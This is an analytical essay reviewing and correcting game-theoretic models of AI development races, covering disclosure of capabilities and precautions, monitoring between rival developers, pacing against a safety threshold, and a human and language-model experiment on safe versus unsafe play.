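A more basic problem is that the formula for s(x) gives an equilibrium of the game as described only when luck plays no part. At m = 4, a state in the middle of the range, with x = 0.72, would choose s = 0.53 under the formula and win 52 percent of races against a rival that also follows it. If the state raises its safety level by 0.01, it gains about 0.0052 because its technology fails less often, but loses about 0.0039 because it wins less often. It would therefore do better to choose a higher safety level than the formula gives, and so would weaker and stronger states.

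The proof in the 2022 draft reaches the same formula and shows where the difference comes from. It adds luck to the rival's capability and then applies the rival's safety rule to the total, so a lucky rival takes more precautions, as a more capable one would, and only part of its luck raises its score. In the contest function, luck is added to the score after the state has chosen its precautions. At the same m, luck therefore matters less in the private calculation than in the public one, and the two risks are not comparable.

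The last column shows the risks from solving the private game numerically when luck enters through the score in both cases. Private information is now safer than public information on both sides of m = 6, by 7 percentage points at m = 4 and 9 at m = 7. Having no information is still the safest, with no risk at m = 4 and about 7 percent at m = 7.

Private information is safer here because equally capable rivals don't know that they are equal. At m = 4, a state with x = 0.72 chooses a safety level of about 0.68 if it doesn't know its rival's capability, but 0.56 if it learns that its rival is exactly as capable.

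These figures are approximate and cover only one pair of values of μ and e, so they do not show that disclosure never helps when luck matters. But they mean that the published example no longer shows a crossing, and Emery-Xu and colleagues base their claim that m affects whether public or private information is safer on that example. Disclosure remains safer where it is already clearly safer in the formulas without luck, provided m is high enough. Its advantage in those formulas is clearest when enmity is low and μ is not too large, as in the earlier example with e = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, where the risk is 19 percent with public information and 70 percent with private. So the case for disclosure seems to depend more on how alike the competitors are, and how little they mind losing, than on luck.

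### The condition for very decisive races

Emery-Xu and colleagues' inequality (2) gives the condition for public information to be riskier than private information without luck. It has a cube where the earlier model has a square, but their own formula for private risk supports the square. If μ is at least 1 + e, the winner takes risks only if both states are below 1 + e. This happens with probability (1 + e)²/μ², and the average risk in those races is one third. The private risk is therefore (1 + e)²/(3μ²), and comparing it with the public risk gives the earlier model's threshold of [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e).

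The cube also appears in the 2022 draft. It makes the threshold too high, so public information looks safe over a wider range than it is.

Even the corrected inequality holds only while the threshold it gives is at least 1 + e, which requires e to be below about 0.62. For higher enmity, the same formulas put the threshold at

μ = e / (1 − [(1 − e)/(1 + e)]^(1/3)).

At e = 0.9 this is 1.44, whereas the printed inequality gives 2.84. The article's main example is therefore almost exactly at the point where public and private information are equally dangerous without luck, with a risk of about 49.5 percent each. In that example, the public curve is above the private curve only at intermediate values of m, and the difference disappears as m grows. Disclosure can matter much more in very decisive races than a reader could easily conclude from this example alone. With μ = 10 and e = 1, public information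 is more than seven times as risky as private information.

### Is AI progress decisive?

For AI in particular, Emery and colleagues saw reasons for both high and low m. Developers were getting large and fairly predictable gains from training known kinds of models on more data with more computing power. If this continued until transformative AI, and especially if new abilities appeared suddenly at some scale, a small lead could settle the race, because competitors would know what to do and the one that did slightly more of it would win.

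They also gave reasons why m might be low. Developers may not know which algorithms lead to transformative AI, and the number of possible ideas may be growing faster than researchers can search through it. This is consistent with economists' finding that researchers in many fields are becoming less productive. Emery and colleagues add that this decline might not continue if AI becomes widely useful in research before it becomes superintelligent. They also suggest that random jumps in progress, which Bostrom had worried about, may make a race safer, because competitors gain less by taking risks.

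The two views are partly compatible, because scaling up a known method may be predictable while the final step to transformative AI still depends on an idea that nobody has had. Predictable scaling also lets a laggard with enough money follow the same path. This would change the size of the capability gap, but not the leader's chance of winning with a given gap.

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that m is hard to quantify. They suggest that states expecting rapid progress, or certain about the key technical facts, probably believe m is high. Certainty is the better sign of a high m. A field can advance quickly while it remains unclear who will reach the goal first, so fast progress alone is weak evidence about m.

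m is hard to measure for other reasons too. A race ends only once, so there is no series of results to estimate the odds from. A developer that stays ahead for years could have a small lead in a race with little luck or a large lead in a race with a lot of luck. The value of m also depends on the unit for the score, which in these models is the speed a competitor gains by dropping every precaution. Nobody has measured this gain for AI developers, and it may differ between them.

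In the basic model, two states that know they are equally capable take full precautions as long as m is no more than 2/e. With e = 0.9 this threshold is 2.2, at which a state without any precautions would beat an equally capable, fully careful rival 90 percent of the time. Many people would doubt that carelessness gives so large an advantage in AI, but the threshold also assumes that a careless winner is certain to cause a disaster. With a hazard factor of 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.44, and the states stop taking full precautions once a careless state's chance of winning passes about 61 percent.

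Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a competitor's beliefs about m also matter. A state that thinks progress depends heavily on luck might still cut corners if it believes its rival thinks the opposite. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that giving in to hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the risk needlessly. In 2023 they gave the excitement about large language models as an example, because experts still expected human-level AI to be decades away. But even a correct forecast of when such AI will arrive would not show whether a small lead decides who builds it.

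They expect m to rise as a technology matures, so they favour openness early in a race and secrecy towards its end. This sequence is hard to follow because states cannot forget what they have learned about each other. A rival's capability changes over time, but its budget, staff and methods usually change slowly, so early disclosure would probably still let states estimate the gap fairly well when the race became decisive.

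## Knowing how careful a rival is

The models so far vary what competitors know about each other's capabilities, but in none of them can competitors see each other's safety levels. Capability is fixed before the race begins, but competitors choose how safe to be, so a competitor may choose different precautions if it knows its rival can see them.

### A careless rival is a faster rival

Take the case from the model with luck where two equally capable states race with m = 4 and e = 0.9. Both choose s = 0.56, and the risk of disaster is 44 percent. The equilibrium condition of Emery-Xu and colleagues also gives a state's best reply to any other safety level its rival might choose:

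| Rival's safety level | Best reply | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 11% |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 26% |
| 0.56 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 65% |
| 0 | 0.32 | 93% |

A state that learns its rival is careless cuts its own precautions, for two reasons. A careless rival is faster, so the state is less likely to win, and in this model its precautions matter only if it wins. A careless rival's victory is also more likely to end in disaster, so losing is worse. At such high enmity this second effect is small.

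If the rival cuts its safety level by 0.26, to 0.30, the state cuts its own by only 0.13. Most of the added risk comes from the rival's cut. The risk would rise from 44 to 63 percent even if the state did not react, and its reaction adds another two percentage points.

So making conduct visible may affect the competitor being watched more than those watching. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both states choose at the same time. If one state instead chooses first and the other sees its choice before replying, extra care by the first makes the second more careful too, which the first wants. In this example, the first state does best to take every precaution, and the second replies with a care level of 0.83. The risk falls from 44 to 11 percent, and expected payoffs rise from 0.31 for each state to 0.40 for the first and 0.58 for the second.

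This works only if the first state cannot change its level of precaution later. Once the second state has chosen 0.83, the first would like to cut its own level to 0.72, so the second needs to see the first's precautions throughout the race, not just at the start. Each state would also rather go second, since the state that goes first wins only 34 percent of the time.

A state may know what its rival wants without being able to see what it does. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the two states have different types of political regime, and regimes may differ in how much they mind a disaster. Fear of disaster works like lower enmity, so if a state comes to regard a disaster as being as bad as winning is good, its effective enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.45. When both states know this, the fearful state chooses a safety level of s = 0.80, and its rival raises its own from 0.56 to 0.70, even though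 the rival's attitude has not changed. The risk falls to 26 percent, but the fearful state now wins only 40 percent of the races, so it might prefer to seem less worried than it is.

### When the loser's accidents also count

So far only the winner's precautions have mattered. Real programmes run many tests before anybody wins, and the loser's tests can go wrong too. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Space Race, in which the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded two months later. They therefore let overall safety be

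γ × the winner's safety level + (1 − γ) × the loser's,

where γ, the winner's share, lies between 0.5 and 1. The basic model has γ = 1. When nobody knows any capability, each state chooses

s = μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)] / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)]), or 1 if that is smaller.

The new part is the first square bracket, which is 1 when γ = 1 and shrinks as the loser's share grows. Part of the effect of a state's care is now to make races that its rival wins safer, and the state values those only at 1 − e. This is a public-good problem, because each state's precautions slow only itself while its rival enjoys some of the benefit. With e = 1, μ = 1 and no luck, going from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 lowers the safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a larger share for the loser makes races more dangerous whatever the states know about capabilities.

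Under this formula, learning that a rival is careless can make a state more careful, even though the rival may cause the disaster anyway. In the example with m = 4 and e = 0.9, equal shares bring both states down to s = 0.31. If one of them then learned that its rival had dropped to 0.1, its best reply would be to raise its own level to 0.38. The rival's carelessness endangers the prize whoever wins it, so the state has less to race for. The state's own precautions still count in full towards the total, because the formula adds the two levels together.

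The worry that a rival's carelessness discourages one's own care fits better if a failure by either state is enough to cause the disaster. Overall safety is then the product of the two states' safety levels, so a rival at 0.3 removes 70 percent of what one's own care would otherwise achieve. It also removes 70 percent of the value of winning. These two effects cancel exactly, so the rival's carelessness matters only because it makes the rival faster. It would discourage care in this way only if precautions did more than slow a state down, for example by requiring spending that stayed the same while the benefit shrank. Real precautions probably do have such added costs, but the race models leave them out.

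### "I am safe while you are"

In a race with many rounds, a competitor can decide how careful to be based on what its rival did in the previous round. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study this in *To regulate or not*, using evolutionary game theory. In their model, participants in a population of 100 imitate successful strategies rather than calculate an equilibrium, so these strategies spread.

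In every round, each of two developers plays either Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs c = 1 and moves a developer forward by one step, while Unsafe costs nothing and moves it forward by v steps, usually 1.5. The developers share a benefit b = 4 each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B = 10,000, which they split if they tie. A developer that has played Unsafe may lose everything in a setback. The probability of this is p times the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe. The model has three strategies. One always plays Safe, another always plays Unsafe, and the third, a copier, starts with Safe and then repeats its rival's previous move.

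Han and colleagues ask how high p has to be before everybody earns more by being safe, and how high before safe strategies actually spread. For the second question they test which strategy does better against an opponent that is equally likely to use either. When v = 1.5 and nobody outside the race monitors it, the thresholds for p are:

| | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones | 0.33 | 0.50 |
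| Always Safe beats Always Unsafe | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| The copier beats Always Unsafe | 0.78 | 0.25 |

In a short race the prize is worth far more than the benefits earned on the way. Two safe developers split the prize, and a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer finishes v times as fast and, with probability 1 − p, gets the whole prize against a safe rival or half against an unsafe one. Developers therefore earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when p > 1 − 1/v, but safe play spreads by imitation only if p > 1 − 1/(3v). With v = 1.5, imitation leads everyone to race when p is between 0.33 and 0.78, although all would earn more by being careful. Copying a rival's choices during the race doesn't help, because a rival that was unsafe in the first round is already ahead and stays ahead even if the other developer matches it from then on.

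In a long race, the income from each round matters far more than the prize. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 in every round against a rival that is always safe, but against a copier it earns 2.4 only once and 2 afterwards. Copying can therefore sustain safe development where always being safe fails to.

The figure of 0.25 overstates this advantage. Han and colleagues' payoff table gives the copier no risk of a setback when it repeatedly plays Unsafe against an unsafe rival, although their own rule makes that risk proportional to how often it plays Unsafe. Including the risk raises the copier's threshold to 0.50, which is still well below 0.64 and is exactly the point above which developers earn more by being safe. Han and colleagues also argue that promoting risk-taking may be necessary in long races, because careful strategies spread even where unsafe ones would earn more. With the risk included,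 the copier no longer produces that result when there is no monitoring.

The comparisons also count only the developers' own earnings. In a version where a setback harms the other developer as well, the thresholds for a short race stay the same. Neither version includes harm to the public, so the model's "preferred collective outcome" could be a poor guide for a government.

Conditional care is harder with more competitors. With five developers in a short race, safe play spreads only if p exceeds 0.94, because a single unsafe developer is enough to win the prize. In the version for several teams, a copier goes back to Unsafe if any team played Unsafe in the previous round, so one careless team can lead all the others to stop playing safe.

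Han and colleagues also model an outside monitor that can catch unsafe developers, who then lose their benefit for that round. In a long race, copying is more useful than unconditional care when monitoring is weak, but less useful when it is strong. A developer that watches its rivals can thus partly replace a regulator, but only if its information is accurate. If a copier mistakes a safe move for an unsafe one, it retaliates, and a rival that also copies retaliates in turn. Han and colleagues do not examine such mistakes because they assume copiers always know what the rival did.

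### What people did in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran a company racing against another participant's company. Choosing Safe moved a company one step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. Participants earned small amounts in every round, as in the earlier model, and the company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Tied companies split the prize.

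Only a winner, or a company that tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of its earnings from the race. The probability was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 that differed between groups. Two companies that always play Safe can each expect to earn 59, and one that always plays Safe against a rival that never does expects 5.4. The other figures depend on the maximum risk:

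| Maximum risk | Always Unsafe against Always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed, round 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 56% |

If companies can only be always safe or always unsafe, both being safe is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at least 0.515, because each company's payoff of 59 is then more than it could expect from switching to unsafe. Both being unsafe is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at most 0.921. Between these values both outcomes are equilibria, so the game is a trust dilemma. At a maximum risk of 0.6, a company does better by choosing Safe only if it thinks its rival is more than about 68 percent likely to be safe. At 0.9, a 3 percent chance is enough.

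Participants chose Unsafe equally often at 0.6 and 0.9, which contradicts the main hypothesis Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They chose it significantly more often in the 0.1 group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race.

One reason may be that participants could change their choice every round, which makes the two thresholds less relevant. Against a company that is always safe, a rival can play Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win the whole prize with very little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies, the three from the earlier model and a copier that starts with Unsafe. Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At a risk of 0.9, the only equilibrium is for both companies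 to be copiers that start with Safe. At 0.1 and 0.6, both companies start with Unsafe and keep playing it in equilibrium.

The participants did seem to respond to each other. After choosing Safe in one round, a participant had about 80 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe in the next if its rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. This was the most robust pattern in the data, but it came from an exploratory analysis and doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's, because each move depends on everything both players have done before.

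The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both participants chose Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice. But after choosing Unsafe themselves, participants who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. So it seems safer to conclude that participants matched their rival's choices than that those who were behind generally took more risks.

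### What language models did in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with AI language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They compared seven models, with 60 players' records from each, to the human data. In the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, and the models ranged from 17 to 83 percent. Pham and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each population's choices, to see which facts about the race best predicted the next move:

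| Player | Unsafe, rounds 1–5 | Predictive weight of the rival's last move | Predictive weight of the gap in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |

GPT-5.4-nano was about as careful on average as the human participants, but its rival's conduct barely predicted its next choice. Claude Sonnet 5 was far more careful than the human participants, and its choices followed the rival's last move about as closely as theirs did. A rival that knew only how often each of these players had been unsafe would therefore struggle to predict how they would react to its own behaviour. The weights show what predicts a choice, not why the player made it, and they can be misleading. For example, Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe at low risk and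 almost never at high risk. Because both copies in a race did the same, the rival's last move appeared to matter when it probably did not.

There are other reasons not to treat these results as evidence about how AI systems would behave in a real race. An instruction describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks changed the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also tested whether an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models in the comparison, so it is unclear how well those kept track of the race.

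Neither experiment tests whether disclosure makes a race safer, because neither varied what the players knew about each other. In the human experiment, every participant saw the rival's last move, accumulated risk and progress, at every level of maximum risk. In the replication, all players saw the same public record before each move. The players also didn't differ in capability, since a given move, Safe or Unsafe, advanced every player by the same number of steps. To test disclosure of conduct, researchers would have to show the rival's moves to some pairs and hide them from others. They would also have to decide what the second group still sees, because a player who knows only its rival's progress can work out how many of its moves were unsafe. For example, a rival that has moved seven steps after six rounds must have played Unsafe twice. Real developers cannot make this calculation, because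 they do not know how fast a fully careful rival would have moved.

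## Watching a rival's progress as the race unfolds

In the models so far, except the repeated games of Han and colleagues, competitors choose their precautions once and cannot adjust to what they see later. Real developers watch each other release new systems and can speed up, slow down or stop in response.

Economists first studied how rivals respond to each other's progress in patent races, where firms compete to make an invention first. Models by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and by Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985 and 1987) let each firm see how far its rival has got. A firm that falls well behind tends to give up or spend less, because it would probably lose anyway, and the leader can then slow down. Both firms try hardest when they are nearly level, because that is when a little extra effort is most likely to decide the race. A firm that is behind has more reason to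 keep trying if a single discovery could put it ahead.

Unlike a sprint for a patent, which at worst wastes money, a sprint towards a dangerous technology also raises the risk of disaster. Secrecy might delay such a sprint. Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani (2011) model firms that improve an invention in private and choose when to claim the prize, knowing that a rival may claim it first. On average, these firms wait longer than firms that can see each other's progress. But the model doesn't include a disaster that would harm all the firms, so it can't show whether the delay improves safety.

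### Keeping pace with a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and fellow economist Andrew Koh, adds a shared disaster to this kind of race. It takes up a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

The frontier is the capability of the more advanced of the two firms. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment. Unless a disaster has happened, each unit of capability a firm adds raises its own profit by a proportion α and lowers its rival's by a smaller proportion β. Both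 firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at top speed. In the pacing pattern, two firms that are level move up to the threshold and then advance as fast as it does. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. The laggard's racing adds no risk here, because risk depends only on the frontier.

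The conditions are simplest if the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant, q. When two firms that are level pace along the threshold, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so their future profits are worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] times today's profit. If both race, profits grow faster, but the risk of losing everything works like extra discounting, so future profits are worth 1/[r + q − (α − β)] times today's profit. Pacing is worth more when q exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). When q is below that value, pacing cannot last, because a firm that breaks away gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does.

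Racing is an equilibrium when the disaster rate q is at most (1 − g)α, the profit growth a leader gives up by slowing to the threshold's speed against a rival that always races. This limit is higher than the minimum disaster rate at which pacing is an equilibrium, so at rates in between, both patterns are equilibria.

One of the paper's examples has g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, which makes both patterns equilibria when q is between 0.5 and 1. At q = 0.9, racing above the threshold for one unit of time carries a 59 percent risk of disaster. Suppose the leader is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. The leader has these options, in multiples of its current profit:

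| What the leader does | What follows | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races | The rival races too | 0.345 |
| Slows to the threshold's speed | The rival catches up and then paces | 0.370 |
| Slows to the threshold's speed | The rival catches up and races on | 0.340 |

The leader should slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same, so this is a trust dilemma. Executives have described their situation in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get.

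A higher disaster rate, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the risk rises steadily with distance above the threshold, a race is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms. Firms already too far above the threshold will not wait for safety research to catch up. In the example with q = 0.9, two firms that are level pause only if the risk of disaster during the pause is below about 11 percent.

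The model makes pacing easier in one respect, by assuming that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. If they disagreed about how much capability is safe, one firm could believe it was pacing while its rival saw it as racing.

### Hidden capability

Pacing also depends on each firm quickly seeing when the other starts racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A capability becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk only when it is deployed. A firm that races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

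In the example, the formulas give these limits on the lag. One unit of time is the time a firm at top speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Disaster rate q | Longest lag at which pacing can last | Hidden lead after that lag |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | pacing cannot last | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | any lag | – |

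A firm whose rival stood still would multiply its profit by 3.4 in 0.61 units of time. At q = 0.6, it would raise its profit by only about 19 percent in the time allowed.

Transparency about internal systems therefore matters most when the risk is moderate. If the risk is low, firms race even if they can see everything. If it is high enough, a firm would not want to race even if it could hide its progress forever. At moderate risk, firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. The paper suggests they could do this by giving an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, access to their internal research. But if there is any lag in seeing each other's progress, two firms that both expect a race will still race, so disclosure can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

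The model assumes that a system is harmless until its developer deploys it, which is doubtful for AI. In May 2026, METR published an assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside companies. If hidden systems are already dangerous, a firm that breaks away takes on the risk before it earns any extra profit, so pacing could survive somewhat longer lags. The public would also be exposed to a risk it could not see.

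### When news of restraint travels slowly

A firm that holds back also needs its rival to notice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study this with a simpler race, in which each firm develops at a fixed speed until it stops for good. Development creates the risk, so the danger ends when the last firm stops, and both firms keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium both have stopped by the point where the disaster rate reaches the proportional increase in profit a firm would get from developing further while its rival stood still. Beyond that point, a firm whose rival has stopped wants to stop too, so each firm can stop there and rely on the other to follow.

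If the news arrives late, a firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and the risk of disaster remains. When the average delay is long enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes. In the paper's example, the average delay must be more than 15 times as long as a race takes, on average, to cause a disaster. So slow news alone seems a weak explanation for endless racing, at least when each firm is sure that the other is rational. With faster news, firms stop, but each would rather stop second, so they go somewhat past the limit.

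The result changes when firms suspect that their rival will never stop. Faster news encourages a firm to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow. But with faster news, a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops.

In the paper's example, each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. The firms can still agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, because waiting for proof would then be too dangerous. If news takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, no firm stops in any equilibrium. Below 0.56, stopping becomes possible again. A partial improvement in monitoring can therefore make the race worse.

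This effect depends on extreme mistrust. With the example's figures, it occurs only if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is reasonable is between about 7 and 12 percent. Above 12 percent, faster news never rules out stopping. The example also assumes that a firm cannot restart, but real developers can pause and resume. Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat of resuming could sustain a longer race or support an earlier stop.

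### Does a shared catastrophe restrain anyone?

In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, a greater danger makes firms more willing to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, argues instead that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to be first to deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The argument compares deploying first with being beaten. Suppose a system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. Deploying costs I, and the first to deploy a safe system gets a prize V while the other side gets nothing. The payoffs are

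deploying first: sV − (1 − s)D − I

being beaten: −(1 − s)D.

The catastrophe term is the same whether a side deploys first or is beaten, so deploying first is better whenever sV exceeds I, however large D is. With s = 0.8, V = 10, I = 1 and D = 100, deploying first is worth −13 and being beaten is worth −20. Each side would rather deploy first than be beaten, although both would be better off if nobody deployed.

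The paper calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from V = 1.25, where deploying first becomes better than losing, to V = 26.25, where deploying would be worthwhile even without a rival. A larger D widens the region by raising only the upper limit.

But these two payoffs leave out the case where neither side deploys, which costs nothing and lets both continue their safety research. If a competitor thinks its rival will deploy with probability p, waiting is worth −20p in the example. Deploying first is better only if p is above 65 percent. In general, p must exceed

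1 − (sV − I) / [(1 − s)D].

The condition again includes D, and a larger D makes a competitor more willing to wait. Doubling D to 200 raises the threshold from 65 to 82.5 percent. The paper also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs through liability or prize-sharing. In this version, such a disaster could slow the race by convincing both sides that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

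The cancellation is complete only if the rival is certain to deploy. The paper explicitly assumes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Some leaders may believe this, but information about a rival is valuable partly because it can change such beliefs.

The risk of a shared catastrophe gives a competitor reason to hold back only to the extent that holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down lowers the frontier and with it the risk. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after development stops. If the risk is high but constant, firms have no reason to stop, because they would face it either way. They stop only if further development would raise the risk enough, and the higher the existing risk, the less they stand to lose by raising it.

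### Is the endgame more dangerous when rivals can see it?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that reliable monitoring would have opposite effects early and late in a race. Early on, the leader can take its time if it sees that its rival is still far from being able to deploy. But a laggard that sees its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. The paper states this second claim without deriving it from its model.

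If the laggard's system is much less safe, however, the laggard does better by letting the leader win. Suppose its rushed system would be safe with probability 0.6 and the leader's with probability 0.8, with the other figures as before. Deploying is then worth −35 to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth −20. The paper uses the same comparison to show that a competitor has an extra reason to deploy first if it believes its system is safer, which the paper calls the saviour premium. For a competitor that knows its system is less safe, the premium is negative and becomes more negative as D grows.

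Enmity can reverse this. In the earlier race models, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. On that scale, leaving aside the cost of deploying, the laggard does better to rush if 0.6 is more than (1 − e) × 0.8, which requires e to be above 0.25. The example's payoffs correspond to an e of only about 0.09, because the loser misses the prize but suffers no further harm. A state that expected the winner to dominate it could easily be above 0.25. A laggard might also persuade itself that its rushed system is as safe as the leader's, in which case it would rush at any level of enmity as long as the prize covered the cost.

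Even if monitoring sets off a sprint near the end of the race, having no monitoring may be worse. Without it, each side has to worry constantly that its rival is about to deploy, and according to the paper, this uncertainty is a main reason for deploying early. The paper also assumes that a system becomes safer the longer its developer works on safety. If the probability of safety after t years is 1 − exp(−0.2t), a sprint in year eight produces a system that is safe with probability 0.80, compared with 0.55 for a race without monitoring that ends in year four. The sprint is therefore an argument against monitoring only if the calm period before it is too short to make the system much safer.

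The paper recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize, which would remove the reason to sprint. In the first example, the loser would have to receive about 49 percent of the prize for competitors to wait as long as a planner who counted both sides' losses would want. It would be hard to get a front-runner to agree to share almost equally when everyone can see it is about to win.

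### The capable laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft working paper, models a race in which a laggard's willingness to gamble follows from the payoffs. Two states gradually learn about a technology and always see each other's level of knowledge, which can be 1, 2 or 3. A state at level 3 can deploy the technology without risk. Before that, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. An attempt may also fail without causing a disaster, in which case the race goes on.

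They find that the effect of a gap depends on enmity and on what the laggard can already do. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits, and catching up raises the risk. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, the laggard gambles, and catching up lowers the risk because it can then get the same performance from a safer version.

A simplified example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the leader will win safely if the laggard does nothing. Each attempt by the laggard has a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 15 percent chance of victory, so if its attempts decide the race, they end in disaster 40 percent of the time. The laggard therefore gambles if e is above 0.4. A weaker laggard with the same chance of disaster but only a 5 percent chance of victory gambles only if e is above 0.67.

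The leader sometimes responds to a reckless laggard by deploying a riskier version itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The race in this model can therefore be most dangerous when one side is visibly behind but still has a chance, whereas in the static models with public information, risk is greatest when the gap is narrow.

Stafford and colleagues also consider a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other. They expect openness to reduce the risk if it lets a hostile and capable laggard catch up with the leader, but to increase it, perhaps dramatically, if it turns a hopeless laggard into a capable one. A state with a temporary lead would also have a reason to use it before its secrets leaked. These effects come from the spread of the technology. States in the model already know how advanced their rivals are, so disclosing a state's level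 but not its methods would not produce these effects.

Two of the model's assumptions affect the comparison between a gap and a tie. Stafford and colleagues consider only the safest equilibrium in each situation, so real rivals could act less safely. They also assume the laggard cannot drop out for good. If it could, they expect the race would be most reckless around the point where the laggard is about to give up.

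### Preventive attack and the threat of sabotage

A laggard that sees its rival about to win can also attack. Stafford and colleagues compare the temptation to deploy early with the incentives for preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016) model preventive war over nuclear weapons. One state tries to develop the weapons, and a second state, which is not racing, tries to stop it. The second state has only imperfect information about its rival's progress, and it is most tempted to attack when it believes its rival is close to success.

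Visible progress can therefore invite an attack, but it can also prevent one. Suppose an attack is worth 0.3 to the observing state. Waiting is worth 0.1 if the rival is about to succeed and 0.5 if it is not, so the state attacks if it thinks success is more than 50 percent likely to be near. These are the chances of an attack if the state can and cannot see its rival's progress:

| How likely the state first thinks it is that success is near | Attack if progress is hidden | Attack if progress is visible |
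|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | never | 30 percent of cases |
| 70 percent | always | 70 percent of cases |

Visibility makes war more likely between rivals that start out calm and less likely between rivals that start out alarmed. The figures are based on the assumption that the initial beliefs are accurate. If an alarmed state overestimates its rival, visibility prevents even more attacks.

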